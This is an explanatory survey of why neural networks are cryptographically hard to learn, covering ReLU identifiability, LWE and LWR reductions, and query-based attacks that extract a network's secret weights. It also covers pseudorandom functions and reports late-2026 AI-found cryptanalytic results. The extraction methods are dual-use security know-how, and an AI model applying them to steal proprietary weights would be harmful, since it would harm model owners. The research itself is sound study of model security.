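# Cryptographic hardness of learning neural networks, exact-recovery attacks, and model secrecy

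## What does it mean to learn or extract a neural network?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. Training is expensive, and someone who has the weights can more easily craft inputs that fool the network or extract private training data from it. Many owners therefore keep the weights secret and let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs. Extraction is the attempt to use those outputs to recover the weights, or at least a copy of the function. Learning, in the theorist's sense, is the more modest attempt to predict the outputs. Learning theorists and cryptanalysts (people who break ciphers) have both studied how far such attempts can go. They measure success differently and make different assumptions about what the outsider can do, so their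 results are easy to misread when compared.

### ReLU networks and their symmetries

Most of the results concern ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and outputs the total z if z is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a set of neurons that all read the same inputs, and a hidden layer is one that lies between the network's input and its output. With two hidden layers the whole function is

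f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂,

where the W's are matrices, the b's are vectors of biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. "Weights" covers both the W's and the b's. Depth means the number of hidden layers, so the network above has depth two. Some authors count the output layer as well and would give it depth three.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

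f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 2) + 1.

The network has seven weights: an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each of its two neurons, and the final constant. Its outputs at 0, 1.5 and 3 are 1, 2 and 2. The graph is flat up to x = 1, rises with slope 2 until x = 2, and then falls with slope −1. The two bends occur at critical points, the inputs at which a neuron switches between off and on. Larger ReLU networks also divide their input space, which may have thousands of dimensions, into cells, and the function is linear inside each cell.

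Different weights can give the same function. Replacing 2·max(0, x − 1) with 0.4·max(0, 5x − 5) changes no output, and neither does swapping the order of the two neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call reordering and positive rescaling the trivial symmetries. Because each hidden neuron has one arbitrary scale factor, the outputs of the small network can reveal only five numbers about its seven weights: the positions of two bends, the change of slope at each, and a constant.

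Some networks have further symmetries, which come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair of networks with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 2) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks compute the same function, even though every neuron in the second points in the opposite direction from its counterpart in the first and no positive rescaling turns one into the other. Reversing a neuron leaves a linear term. Here the three terms, x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, add up to the constant −4, which the change in the final bias cancels.

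Weights are identifiable if the network's function determines them up to reordering and rescaling. For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan proved that weights with only these symmetries are dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to any weights can produce such weights. For deeper networks whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two, Grillo and Montúfar proved that a whole region of weight space is identifiable. They also constructed whole regions where the weights are not identifiable even though no neuron is superfluous.

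Identifiability concerns whether a network's behaviour contains enough information to determine its weights, regardless of how hard they are to compute. In the 1990s Charles Fefferman proved that the complete input-output behaviour of a network with smooth, S-shaped activation functions determines its architecture and weights up to simple symmetries, but his proof gave no practical way to compute them.

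### What the outsider may ask

With random examples, the learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), where x is drawn from some distribution rather than chosen by the learner. With value queries, the learner chooses any input and receives the network's numerical output. With hard-label queries, it also chooses the input but receives only the winning label, such as "dog" or "car". If there are only two classes, this is a single bit. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) lists three levels of access between value and hard-label queries: the winning label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, and the probabilities of all labels.

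A learner who chooses the inputs can need far fewer of them. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Ozer and Yun, 2026), gives the example of a line through the centre of a circle that divides its points into two classes. Locating the line to within an angle ε from random examples takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because some must fall close to the line on both sides. A learner who chooses the points can halve the remaining range of possible angles with each query. For ε = 0.001, that means about a dozen queries instead of about a thousand examples.

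Being able to choose the inputs can make a problem that looks intractable easy. Suppose a device holds a secret string of n bits. Given an n-bit input, it reports, with occasional errors, whether the number of positions at which both strings have a 1 is odd or even. According to Ozer and Yun, the fastest known method of finding the secret from random inputs takes about 2^(n/log n) time. With queries, one can submit a random input and then the same input with its i-th bit flipped. Barring errors, the two answers differ exactly when the i-th bit of the secret is 1. Taking the majority result over a number of repetitions proportional to log n corrects for the errors, so the whole secret can be found in polynomial time.

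### What counts as success

The least demanding goal is an approximate predictor, meaning any program h for which the average of (f(x) − h(x))² is small when x is drawn from a stated distribution. A stricter goal is a functionally equivalent network, which must match f at every input, including inputs that would never occur in use. The most demanding goal is the weights themselves, up to symmetry. Exact recovery means finding weights that give the target's function everywhere. If the target is identifiable and the attacker uses the same architecture, these are the owner's weights up to reordering and rescaling.

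Knowing the weights up to symmetry gives a functionally equivalent network, which is also an approximate predictor for every distribution. The converses can fail, because an equivalent network yields the owner's weights only if they are identifiable, and a good predictor may be far from equivalent. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs networks only 3k neurons wide that return zero on all but a fraction p^−k of their inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. An attacker may have to try about p^k inputs before seeing a nonzero output. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 4, that is over four billion queries. But a predictor that always outputs zero is wrong on at most one input in four billion, so these networks are trivial to learn approximately.

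They also showed that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known. Every claim of exact recovery therefore relies on some assumption that excludes the hard cases. An attacker who only wants a good classifier can pursue the easier goal of accuracy on the task, for which correcting the target's mistakes is better than copying them.

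Experiments cannot check every input or compute with infinite precision. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) therefore call two networks (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Their attack used about three million value queries and took under an hour to copy a digit-recognition network with roughly 100,000 weights to within a worst-case error of 2^−25 (about 3 × 10^−8).

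These implications determine how to compare results. A proof that learning is hard is stronger when it assumes an easier goal and more access, because it then also applies to every harder goal and every weaker form of access. An attack is stronger when it achieves a harder goal with less access.

### What a hardness proof proves

A method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Size here includes the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the inverse of the permitted error. This standard is coarse, but it separates polynomial from exponential growth. For n = 256, n² is 65,536, while 2^n is about 10^77. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary multi-core server to extract a network on which an older hard-label attack would have needed 2^256 steps.

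A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient method fails on some instances. It is hard on average if every efficient method fails on nearly all instances drawn at random. NP-hardness is worst-case hardness. For example, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights make a network of three neurons with yes-or-no outputs fit a given list of examples. This result would hold even if only a few contrived lists were hard. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because users draw their keys at random and almost every key must be safe. MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026) defines the basic object of cryptography, the one-way function, as a function that is easy to compute but that no efficient program can invert on more than a negligible share of random inputs. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but researchers believe they do because long efforts to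 break the candidates have failed.

A proof that learning is hard under a cryptographic assumption shows that an efficient learner would break the cryptography. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard argument with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. An attacker can encrypt random messages to get as many pairs of ciphertext and message as desired, and these pairs are random examples of the decryption function. Suppose some small network computes that function and an efficient learner exists for networks of that size. From the pairs, the learner would produce a program that predicts the message behind a fresh ciphertext better than guessing does. That would break the encryption, so no such learner exists if the encryption is secure.

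Kearns and Valiant gave the first proofs of this sort. According to *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), they showed that constant-depth threshold circuits, which are close relatives of neural networks, are hard to learn if problems such as breaking RSA encryption are hard. Klivans and Sherstov later based their proof on the shortest vector problem, which is to find the nonzero point closest to the origin in a regular grid with many dimensions. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) stresses that their assumption is a worst-case one, whereas other hardness proofs for networks assume that certain generators of random-looking output are secure on average. A worst-case assumption is attractive because only a method that solves every instance would refute it. Zhao points out that the hard inputs in all these proofs are encrypted random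 messages, which look nothing like photographs or sentences, so the theorems leave open whether networks are easy to learn on natural data.

In the encryption argument, the attacker only runs the learned program and never looks inside it, so the attack works whether the program is a network, a lookup table or anything else. A learner that may return any kind of program is called improper, while a proper learner must return a member of the class it is learning. Improper learning can be much easier. Consider formulas that join three terms by "or", where each term joins conditions by "and". Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient proper learner exists for them. An improper learner can use the fact that these formulas can be multiplied out. With two terms, for example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" becomes "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". With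 three terms, every clause of the result has three conditions. The learner can therefore start with all possible three-condition clauses, of which there are at most eight million for 100 variables, and remove each clause that is false on an example labelled true. Given enough examples, the remaining clauses joined by "and" predict well, though they make a much larger formula than the original.

Hardness for proper learners may thus come only from the requirement that the output belong to the class. If a class is hard even for improper learners, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict well. This also rules out efficient exact recovery, since the recovered weights could be used to predict. Hardness for improper learners is also more difficult to prove, and *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) notes that no one had managed to base it on NP-hardness. The usual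 NP-hardness proofs show that it is NP-hard to decide whether some member of the class fits the examples, but an improper learner may fit them with a predictor outside the class.

### Networks as ciphers

A block cipher is a keyed function that scrambles fixed-size blocks of text. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary chooses texts, sees their encrypted versions, and tries to work out the key. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that extracting a neural network is the same problem, with the secret weights as the key, the queries as the plaintexts, and the outputs as the ciphertexts. Block ciphers and ReLU networks also both alternate between linear steps, which mix everything together, and simple nonlinear steps, which act on small parts. In both, the nonlinear steps are public and the secrets enter through the linear ones. The attacks on networks therefore borrow from differential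 cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes in the input propagate through a cipher.

Designers spent decades making ciphers withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while training makes a network accurate and does nothing to hide its weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore thought it would be surprising if networks resisted attackers who choose the inputs. They list other differences between ciphers and networks. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone can tell its output from random noise, but an attack on a network succeeds only if it recovers the weights. Networks usually map large inputs to small outputs, so many inputs share an output. Networks also compute with rounded real numbers, while ciphers use exact arithmetic on finite sets, so someone attacking a network must handle rounding errors at every step.

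However, someone can choose a network's weights by hand so that it computes a cipher-like function. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can approximate every ReLU network of a certain constant depth, even if it can query the network's value at any point. Their proof uses pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that look random, and assumes only that one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard. Yet in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered all 935,370 weights of an image classifier with four hidden layers from hard-label queries alone. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can stall this method, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) observes that the polynomial-time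 attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and reach only fairly small or simple networks. The hardness theorem and the attack are logically compatible, because the theorem rules out an efficient method that works for all networks and the attack works for some. Neither result identifies the property that determines whether a given network can be extracted, or gives an owner a way to deliberately make a network resistant to extraction.

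## Why are neural networks hard to learn from random examples?

An efficient learner for a class of functions breaks every cryptosystem whose decryption function belongs to the class. Applying this idea, due to Kearns and Valiant, to neural networks requires a cryptosystem whose decryption function a small network can compute. Klivans and Sherstov used lattice-based cryptosystems to study the hardness of learning intersections of half-spaces. A half-space is the set of points on one side of a plane, such as the points with w·x ≥ b, and an intersection of half-spaces is the set of points that lie in all of them. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021), they showed that if the shortest vector problem is hard, no efficient learner, even an improper one, can learn intersections of n^ε half-spaces in n dimensions, for a constant ε > 0.

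A small ReLU network can test whether a point x lies in such an intersection. Suppose the inputs, weights and thresholds are whole numbers. For each half-space w·x ≥ b, let t = b − w·x, which is positive exactly when x is outside the half-space. Then ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 1 if x is outside and 0 if it is inside. Adding these terms counts the half-spaces that exclude x, and a final ReLU(1 − count) gives 1 inside the intersection and 0 outside. An efficient algorithm for learning such networks could therefore also learn intersections of half-spaces. Daniely and Vardi later removed the ReLU at the output and reduced the number of neurons. Under a different assumption, they proved that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on binary inputs whenever the number of hidden neurons grows with n, however slowly.

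### Hardness for every input distribution and for a fixed one

Both of these theorems exclude only a learner that succeeds for every input distribution. To prove such a theorem, it is enough to find one distribution on which the learner fails, and the encryption argument uses ciphertexts as the inputs. Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, points out that such a theorem need not imply hardness for uniformly random inputs. For example, the fastest method Daniely and Vardi cite for learning formulas that join "and" terms by "or" under every distribution takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, but if the inputs are uniform, a method by Linial, Mansour and Nisan needs only quasi-polynomial time (n raised to some power of log n).

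A proof that learning is hard under one fixed input distribution must give the hypothetical learner inputs that follow exactly that distribution. Daniely and Vardi do this with a local pseudorandom generator, which stretches n secret bits into n^s bits for some s > 1. Each output bit depends on only k secret bits, where k is a constant. The choice of those k bits and the rule that combines them are public. They assume that for every s, some rule makes the output hard to distinguish from random bits.

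The generator becomes a learning problem if the input encodes k positions and the label is the corresponding output bit. The encoding uses k blocks of n bits, each with a single 0 to mark a position. Suppose a learner works when each input bit is independently 1 with probability 1 − 1/n. To test a string of output bits, an attacker draws inputs from this distribution. For k = 5, about one draw in 150 is a valid encoding. The attacker replaces each valid encoding with the next one from the test string and labels it with the matching output bit. The attacker labels all other draws 1.

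The inputs then have the distribution that the learner requires. If the string came from the generator, a small formula fits all the labels, so the learner's program must predict fresh examples well. If the string is random, no program can predict the labels of valid encodings better than guessing. The attacker can therefore distinguish the two cases by measuring the program's error on a test set, which breaks the generator.

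### Learning with errors and learning with rounding

Most of the later proofs use a lattice-based problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret w is a vector of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a uniformly random vector x of the same kind and the label w·x + e mod q, where e is a small random error. The task is to find w or, in the decision version, to tell the labels from uniformly random numbers. *Fundamental Limitations of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Architectures* (2026) notes that without the errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds w in polynomial time. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating several lattice problems in the worst case.

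A neural network has no random errors, since it gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Learning with rounding (LWR) replaces the error with a deterministic loss of information. It divides the range from 0 to q − 1 into p equal parts and reports only which part contains w·x mod q:

f_w(x) = (1/p) · round((p/q) · (w·x mod q)),

where a value that rounds up to p counts as 0. Take q = 9, p = 3, the secret w = (2, 5, 7) and the input x = (4, 1, 3). The inner product is 8 + 5 + 21 = 34, which leaves 7 when divided by 9. A third of 7 rounds to 2, so the label is 2/3. Remainders of 5 and 6 would give the same label.

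Chen and colleagues showed that one hidden layer is enough to compute such a function on discrete inputs. First, leave out the reduction mod q. The plain inner product t = w·x is a whole number, and in the example it is at most 3 · 8 · 8 = 192 for any secret. In general it takes only polynomially many values if q is polynomial in n. Next, plot the label against t. The label depends on t alone, and as t runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, the labels are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, and then the pattern repeats with period 9. Finally, join the points by straight lines. A piecewise linear graph needs one ReLU for each bend, and its output weight is the change of slope there. The first period is

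(1/3) · [ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 4) − ReLU(t − 5) − 2·ReLU(t − 7) + 2·ReLU(t − 8)].

Each later period repeats these six neurons with the biases shifted by another 9. Since t = w·x, every neuron has the form ReLU(w·x − j), with the same input weights w and its own bias. For three inputs and q = 9, 128 neurons are enough. Between whole numbers, the graph takes values that have no meaning in LWR, but discrete inputs never produce them.

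If LWR is hard, no efficient learner can predict these networks' outputs from uniformly random examples, although a learner that can choose the inputs can easily find the secret. Many algorithms that learn networks with one hidden layer assume that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. The LWR networks violate this condition because all their neurons have the same weight vector.

Basing this result on LWE instead of LWR is difficult. With m examples, errors up to B and p output levels, the best reduction from LWE to LWR that Chen and colleagues cite requires q to be at least of order m·B·p. But the size of the network grows with q, so q must be fixed before the learner decides how many examples to use. The reduction therefore doesn't cover a learner that uses a large enough polynomial number of examples. Researchers conjecture that LWR remains hard with a fixed polynomial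 q and any polynomial number of examples, and Chen and colleagues also had to assume this.

### Gaussian inputs

Neural networks used in practice take real numbers as inputs, which theorists usually model as independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Many learning algorithms exist for Gaussian inputs, so hardness in this setting does not come from a contrived choice of inputs.

Daniely and Vardi proved in 2021 that ReLU networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs if local pseudorandom generators exist. They call this depth three because they count the output neuron, which also has a ReLU. Their proof extends a function of bits to real inputs by treating the sign of each input as a bit. This adds two layers to a network that computes the function on bits.

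Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers to two in 2022. Their lift adds only one layer, but it works only for functions determined by a whole number with polynomially many possible values. This includes LWR functions but not the functions from local generators. The lifted networks are slightly larger than polynomial in the number of inputs that matter, so a polynomial-time learner would solve LWR in quasi-polynomial time. The theorem therefore assumes that LWR is hard even for quasi-polynomial-time attacks. It rules out only learners that can reach an average squared error as small as 1/d^c for some constant c, where d is the number of inputs. A learner whose error stays at a small constant could still exist.

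For networks with one hidden layer, the explanation so far relies on noise in the labels. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) study examples (x, f(x) + η), where x is a d-dimensional Gaussian input and η is independent Gaussian noise. They prove that if the noise shrinks no faster than 1/d^c for some constant c, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than always predicting the average label, unless a quantum computer can efficiently approximate the shortest vector problem to within a polynomial factor. The proof requires a network with slightly more than √(d log d) neurons.

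Their proof uses a continuous version of LWE. The secret is a random unit vector w, and each input x has the label z = γ(w·x) + ξ mod 1, where ξ is small Gaussian noise and the frequency γ is at least 2√d. Applying a triangle wave of period 1 to z gives the triangle wave of γ(w·x) plus a small error, because the wave is not steep. This error depends on x, but adding somewhat larger Gaussian noise makes the total error almost exactly Gaussian and independent of x. A ReLU network can match the triangle wave exactly on any bounded interval, with one neuron per bend. With overwhelming probability w·x stays within a few multiples of √(log d), so about √d · √(log d) neurons are enough for the inputs that occur. A learner that beats the constant prediction would therefore detect the hidden direction w, which would solve continuous LWE.

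The theorem does not apply if the labels contain no noise. Li and colleagues extend it to much smaller noise. They show that a learner that tolerated any noise level larger than about e^(−√d) would be a breakthrough in lattice algorithms. The case of exponentially small noise remains open. One reason not to assume hardness there is that LLL, a classical lattice algorithm, learns a single neuron with a cosine activation from noise-free labels, because exact labels provide enough digits to reconstruct the secret. It is unknown whether another method that depends on exact labels could learn every noise-free network with one hidden layer. An interface that returns a network's exact output adds no such noise, so the owner of a shallow network cannot rely on this theorem.

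### Statistical queries and the example of parity

Some lower bounds need no cryptographic assumption because they apply only to restricted learners. A statistical-query (SQ) learner proposes a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over all examples, with an error of up to some tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. Chen and colleagues list noisy gradient descent and tensor methods among the algorithms that fit this description. Daniely and Vardi note that stochastic gradient descent does not fit it, because it looks at training points one by one.

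For two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues proved that a statistical query (SQ) learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. Researchers had doubted that such a bound was possible without label noise. Vempala and Wilmes had found an artificial SQ algorithm that learns any class of real-valued functions in which two different members almost never give the same output. Chen and colleagues avoided this algorithm by building networks that give the same output as one another on a sizeable share of inputs. For one hidden layer, the known bounds cover only correlational queries, which are limited to averages of the label y times a function of the input x.

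Parity functions show both why SQ bounds hold and how little they can mean. A parity function labels each input by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in a secret set S of its n positions. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of a single query with all 2^n parities therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with that query. For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query can rule out at most a million of about 10^30 candidates.

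But a learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as a linear equation mod 2 in 100 unknown bits. Slightly more than 100 examples determine S, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million steps. An SQ bound can therefore hold for functions that are easy to learn. The bound of Chen and colleagues can start from parity functions, and someone who knew the construction could recover the parity labels from a usable share of the examples and then use elimination. Their LWR theorem also covers algorithms that use individual examples, but it relies on an assumption.

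Gaussian elimination fails on noisy labels because it adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of 50 labels has only about a 50.0007% chance of being right. Finding S from such labels is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), which is LWE with q = 2 and random flips as the errors.

### Noise-free labels from worst-case lattice problems

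In November 2026 Qian closed much of the gap between LWE and deterministic labels. His construction, learning with algebraic rounding, fixes all its parameters in advance and stays secure for any polynomial number of examples, assuming that quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate standard problems on general lattices in the worst case.

Each example contains a uniformly random matrix instead of a vector, and multiplying it by the secret mod q gives a block of d numbers v₁, …, v_d. The label comes from rounding combinations of these numbers. A toy version with q = d = 3, far too small to be secure, computes the whole numbers v₁ + v₃, v₂ − v₁ + v₃ and v₃ − v₂, divides each by 3, rounds down, and adds the results mod 3. For the block (2, 1, 2), the combinations are 4, 1 and 1. Dividing and rounding down gives 1, 0 and 0, so the label is 1. For the block (0, 2, 1), the combinations are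 1, 3 and −1, which become 0, 1 and −1, so the label is 0.

In the proof, an LWE error can change a rounded label, which would make the label depend on the error. Qian solves this by moving the errors into the set of blocks whose label is zero. The reduction has no access to the errors, so it picks a random public matrix Q and an offset β independently of them and transforms the whole example. The public matrix A becomes QA and the noisy answer b becomes Qb + β, which turns the error e into Qe + β. Qian chooses the distribution of Q and β so that the new error is almost uniform over the zero-label blocks, while QA stays exactly uniform. Every block of d numbers splits uniquely into a zero-label block and a label, so the label does not depend on a uniform zero-label error.

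ReLU networks of polynomial size with two hidden layers can compute these labels on a uniform finite grid of inputs. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner can predict the labels from noise-free random examples, even if it has a quantum computer and may return any kind of program. A number of examples proportional to the secret's length is enough to determine the secret, but known methods for finding it require exhaustive search. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems, including the reduction from worst-case lattice problems to the labels. Qian's theorem uses a better-supported assumption than the 2022 theorem for two hidden layers, which relied on LWR, but it applies to inputs on a grid rather than Gaussian inputs.

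### How the assumptions stand in late 2026

LWE has survived several attempts to break it. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the best general lattice methods take about 2^(0.292d) steps in dimension d on ordinary computers and 2^(0.257d) on quantum ones. These figures are for known algorithms, and better ones may exist. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, but withdrew the claim within days, after two researchers independently found an error in one step. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to LWE. Daniel Apon found a false lemma in Simon's argument. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then proved that Simon's procedure discards too much information to find the secret, and checked their main bound in Lean. Simon has not withdrawn his claim, but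 Fernandez finds that his reply does not resolve the problem.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that in theory solves some structured versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time. Structured versions, which practical cryptosystems often use, have algebraic relations among the equations that save space and time, so they are a different problem from ordinary LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that breaking even the smallest standardised parameters would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only when the algebraic structure has an extremely large degree, while the standards use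 degrees of 256 to 1,024.

The hardness theorems described above rely on unstructured lattices or on no lattices at all. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for their security. If a quasi-polynomial method extended to unstructured LWR, it would refute the assumption behind the 2022 theorem for two hidden layers, even if LWR had no polynomial-time solution.

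Another advance casts doubt on whether these problems take exponential time to solve, but it does not threaten the hardness theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses this result to attack structured LWE with binary secrets and sketches extensions to unstructured LWE. The new running times are only slightly below exponential. To contradict the theorems, a learner would have to run in polynomial time or, for LWR, quasi-polynomial time. The attack is also far from practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071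 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The hardness of LWR has not yet been proved from the hardness of standard LWE when the modulus is polynomial and the number of examples is unlimited. A system that uses LWR can be broken even if LWR itself is hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break a commitment scheme, which is meant to bind a sender to a hidden message. The scheme relied on a structured form of LWR, but a flaw in its design, not in the rounding problem, let them open its commitments to any message.

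The evidence for local generators is different, because no one has derived their security from a worst-case problem. Benny Applebaum proved that they exist if certain simple local functions are hard to invert. The leading candidate XORs a few secret bits with the majority of some others. It resists two broad families of attack, linear and algebraic, which included every attack Daniely and Vardi knew of in 2021. Recovering a generator's secret means satisfying many constraints, each on k bits, so OpenAI's algorithm applies too, but it again takes far more than polynomial time.

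The classical method for LPN mentioned earlier takes about 2^(n/log n) time, which is far from polynomial. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) lists the existence of an efficient quantum algorithm for LPN as an open problem. An efficient quantum algorithm for LWE is unlikely because it would also solve hard lattice problems, but the survey treats LPN as a separate question.

Decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) is the assumption most in doubt. It concerns a group, such as the points of an elliptic curve, with a public element g. DDH assumes that an attacker given g^a and g^b, for secret numbers a and b, cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm computes the secret exponents in polynomial time on a quantum computer, so DDH can be secure only against attackers without one. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that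 researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The statement names no algorithms but says the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that one cryptographer inferred from a government checklist that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably affected, while a security firm read the same list as only an inventory. Even a confirmed attack on those curves would not show that DDH fails in every group. For neural networks, DDH matters mainly in the theorem by Chen and colleagues on learners who may choose their inputs, and that theorem needs only one of DDH and LWE to hold.

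## When does choosing the queries not help?

Many functions, such as parity with noisy labels, are hard to learn from random examples but become easy once the learner can choose the inputs. Without noise, n queries are enough to learn a parity, because the label of the string whose only 1 is in position i shows whether the secret set contains i.

A similar method breaks the LWR functions, which networks with one hidden layer can compute. Suppose the secret w is a whole number from 0 to 15, and a query c returns the label (c·w mod 16)/4, rounded down. The label then gives the first two of the four binary digits of c·w mod 16. If w is 11, or 1011 in binary, the query c = 1 returns 2, or 10 in binary, which gives the first two digits of w. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and reducing mod 16 drops the digit that overflows. The query c = 2 therefore returns 1,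 or 01 in binary, which gives the middle two digits of w, and c = 4 returns 3, or 11 in binary, which gives the last two.

If the secret is a vector w, the learner can choose a query x with c in position i and zeros everywhere else, so that w·x = c·wᵢ. With 256 entries, q = 4,096 and 16 possible labels, each label gives four of an entry's twelve binary digits. Three queries per entry, or 768 in total, are therefore enough to recover the whole secret.

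A learner who chooses its queries can also learn the functions that Qian based on worst-case lattice problems. Suppose the learner submits a matrix with a vector r in the first row and zeros in the others. If s is the secret, the label is 0 when r·s is a multiple of q, and q − 1 otherwise. The learner can use this to test whether one entry of s equals t times another, for each t from 0 to q − 1, and so find the ratios between all the entries. This leaves at most q − 1 candidates for s, and the learner can identify the right one with a modest number of random examples. The attack takes polynomial time because q is only polynomially large.

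Hardness of learning from random examples therefore does not carry over to learning with queries. The same gap exists for finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. According to Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995), an algorithm can learn automata in polynomial time if it can make queries, but Kearns and Valiant showed that learning them without queries is as hard as certain cryptographic problems.

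### Pseudorandom functions

Alan Turing once set up a small program on a Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another. As Bogdanov and Rosen recount in *Pseudorandom Functions*, he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali made this idea precise by defining pseudorandom functions.

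A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_s, one for each key s. Anyone who knows s can compute F_s(x) efficiently. Without the key, no efficient program D can do noticeably better than guessing in the following game. A box contains either F_s, for a random key s, or a truly random function R, whose outputs are independent coin flips. D queries the box at inputs of its choice, which may depend on earlier answers, and then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

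|Pr[D outputs 1 when the box contains F_s] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the box contains R]|.

The family is pseudorandom if every efficient D has a negligible advantage, one that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c, where n is the key length. For a weak pseudorandom function, the box picks the inputs uniformly at random and D receives only the resulting pairs. Qian's functions are weakly pseudorandom under the lattice assumption, but they are not fully pseudorandom because an all-zero matrix always gives the label 0.

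Someone with unlimited computing power can recover a pseudorandom function's key from its answers to queries. With a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs, a wrong key matches each answer about half the time, so 200 answers would normally rule out every wrong key. But finding the right key might require trying about 2^128 keys. Bogdanov and Rosen note that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, so they rest on the weakest assumption in common use in cryptography.

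### From a learner to a distinguisher

Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, even with queries. Suppose F_s takes k-bit inputs and returns one bit. Suppose also that an efficient learner makes at most m queries and then outputs a program h that is right at a random input with probability at least 1/2 + δ, averaged over the choice of key. Then the following program D can tell what the box contains:

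1. Run the learner, pass its queries to the box, and return the box's answers.
2. When the learner outputs h, draw a fresh input x* uniformly from the 2^k possible inputs.
3. Query the box at x*. Output 1 if the answer equals h(x*), and 0 otherwise.

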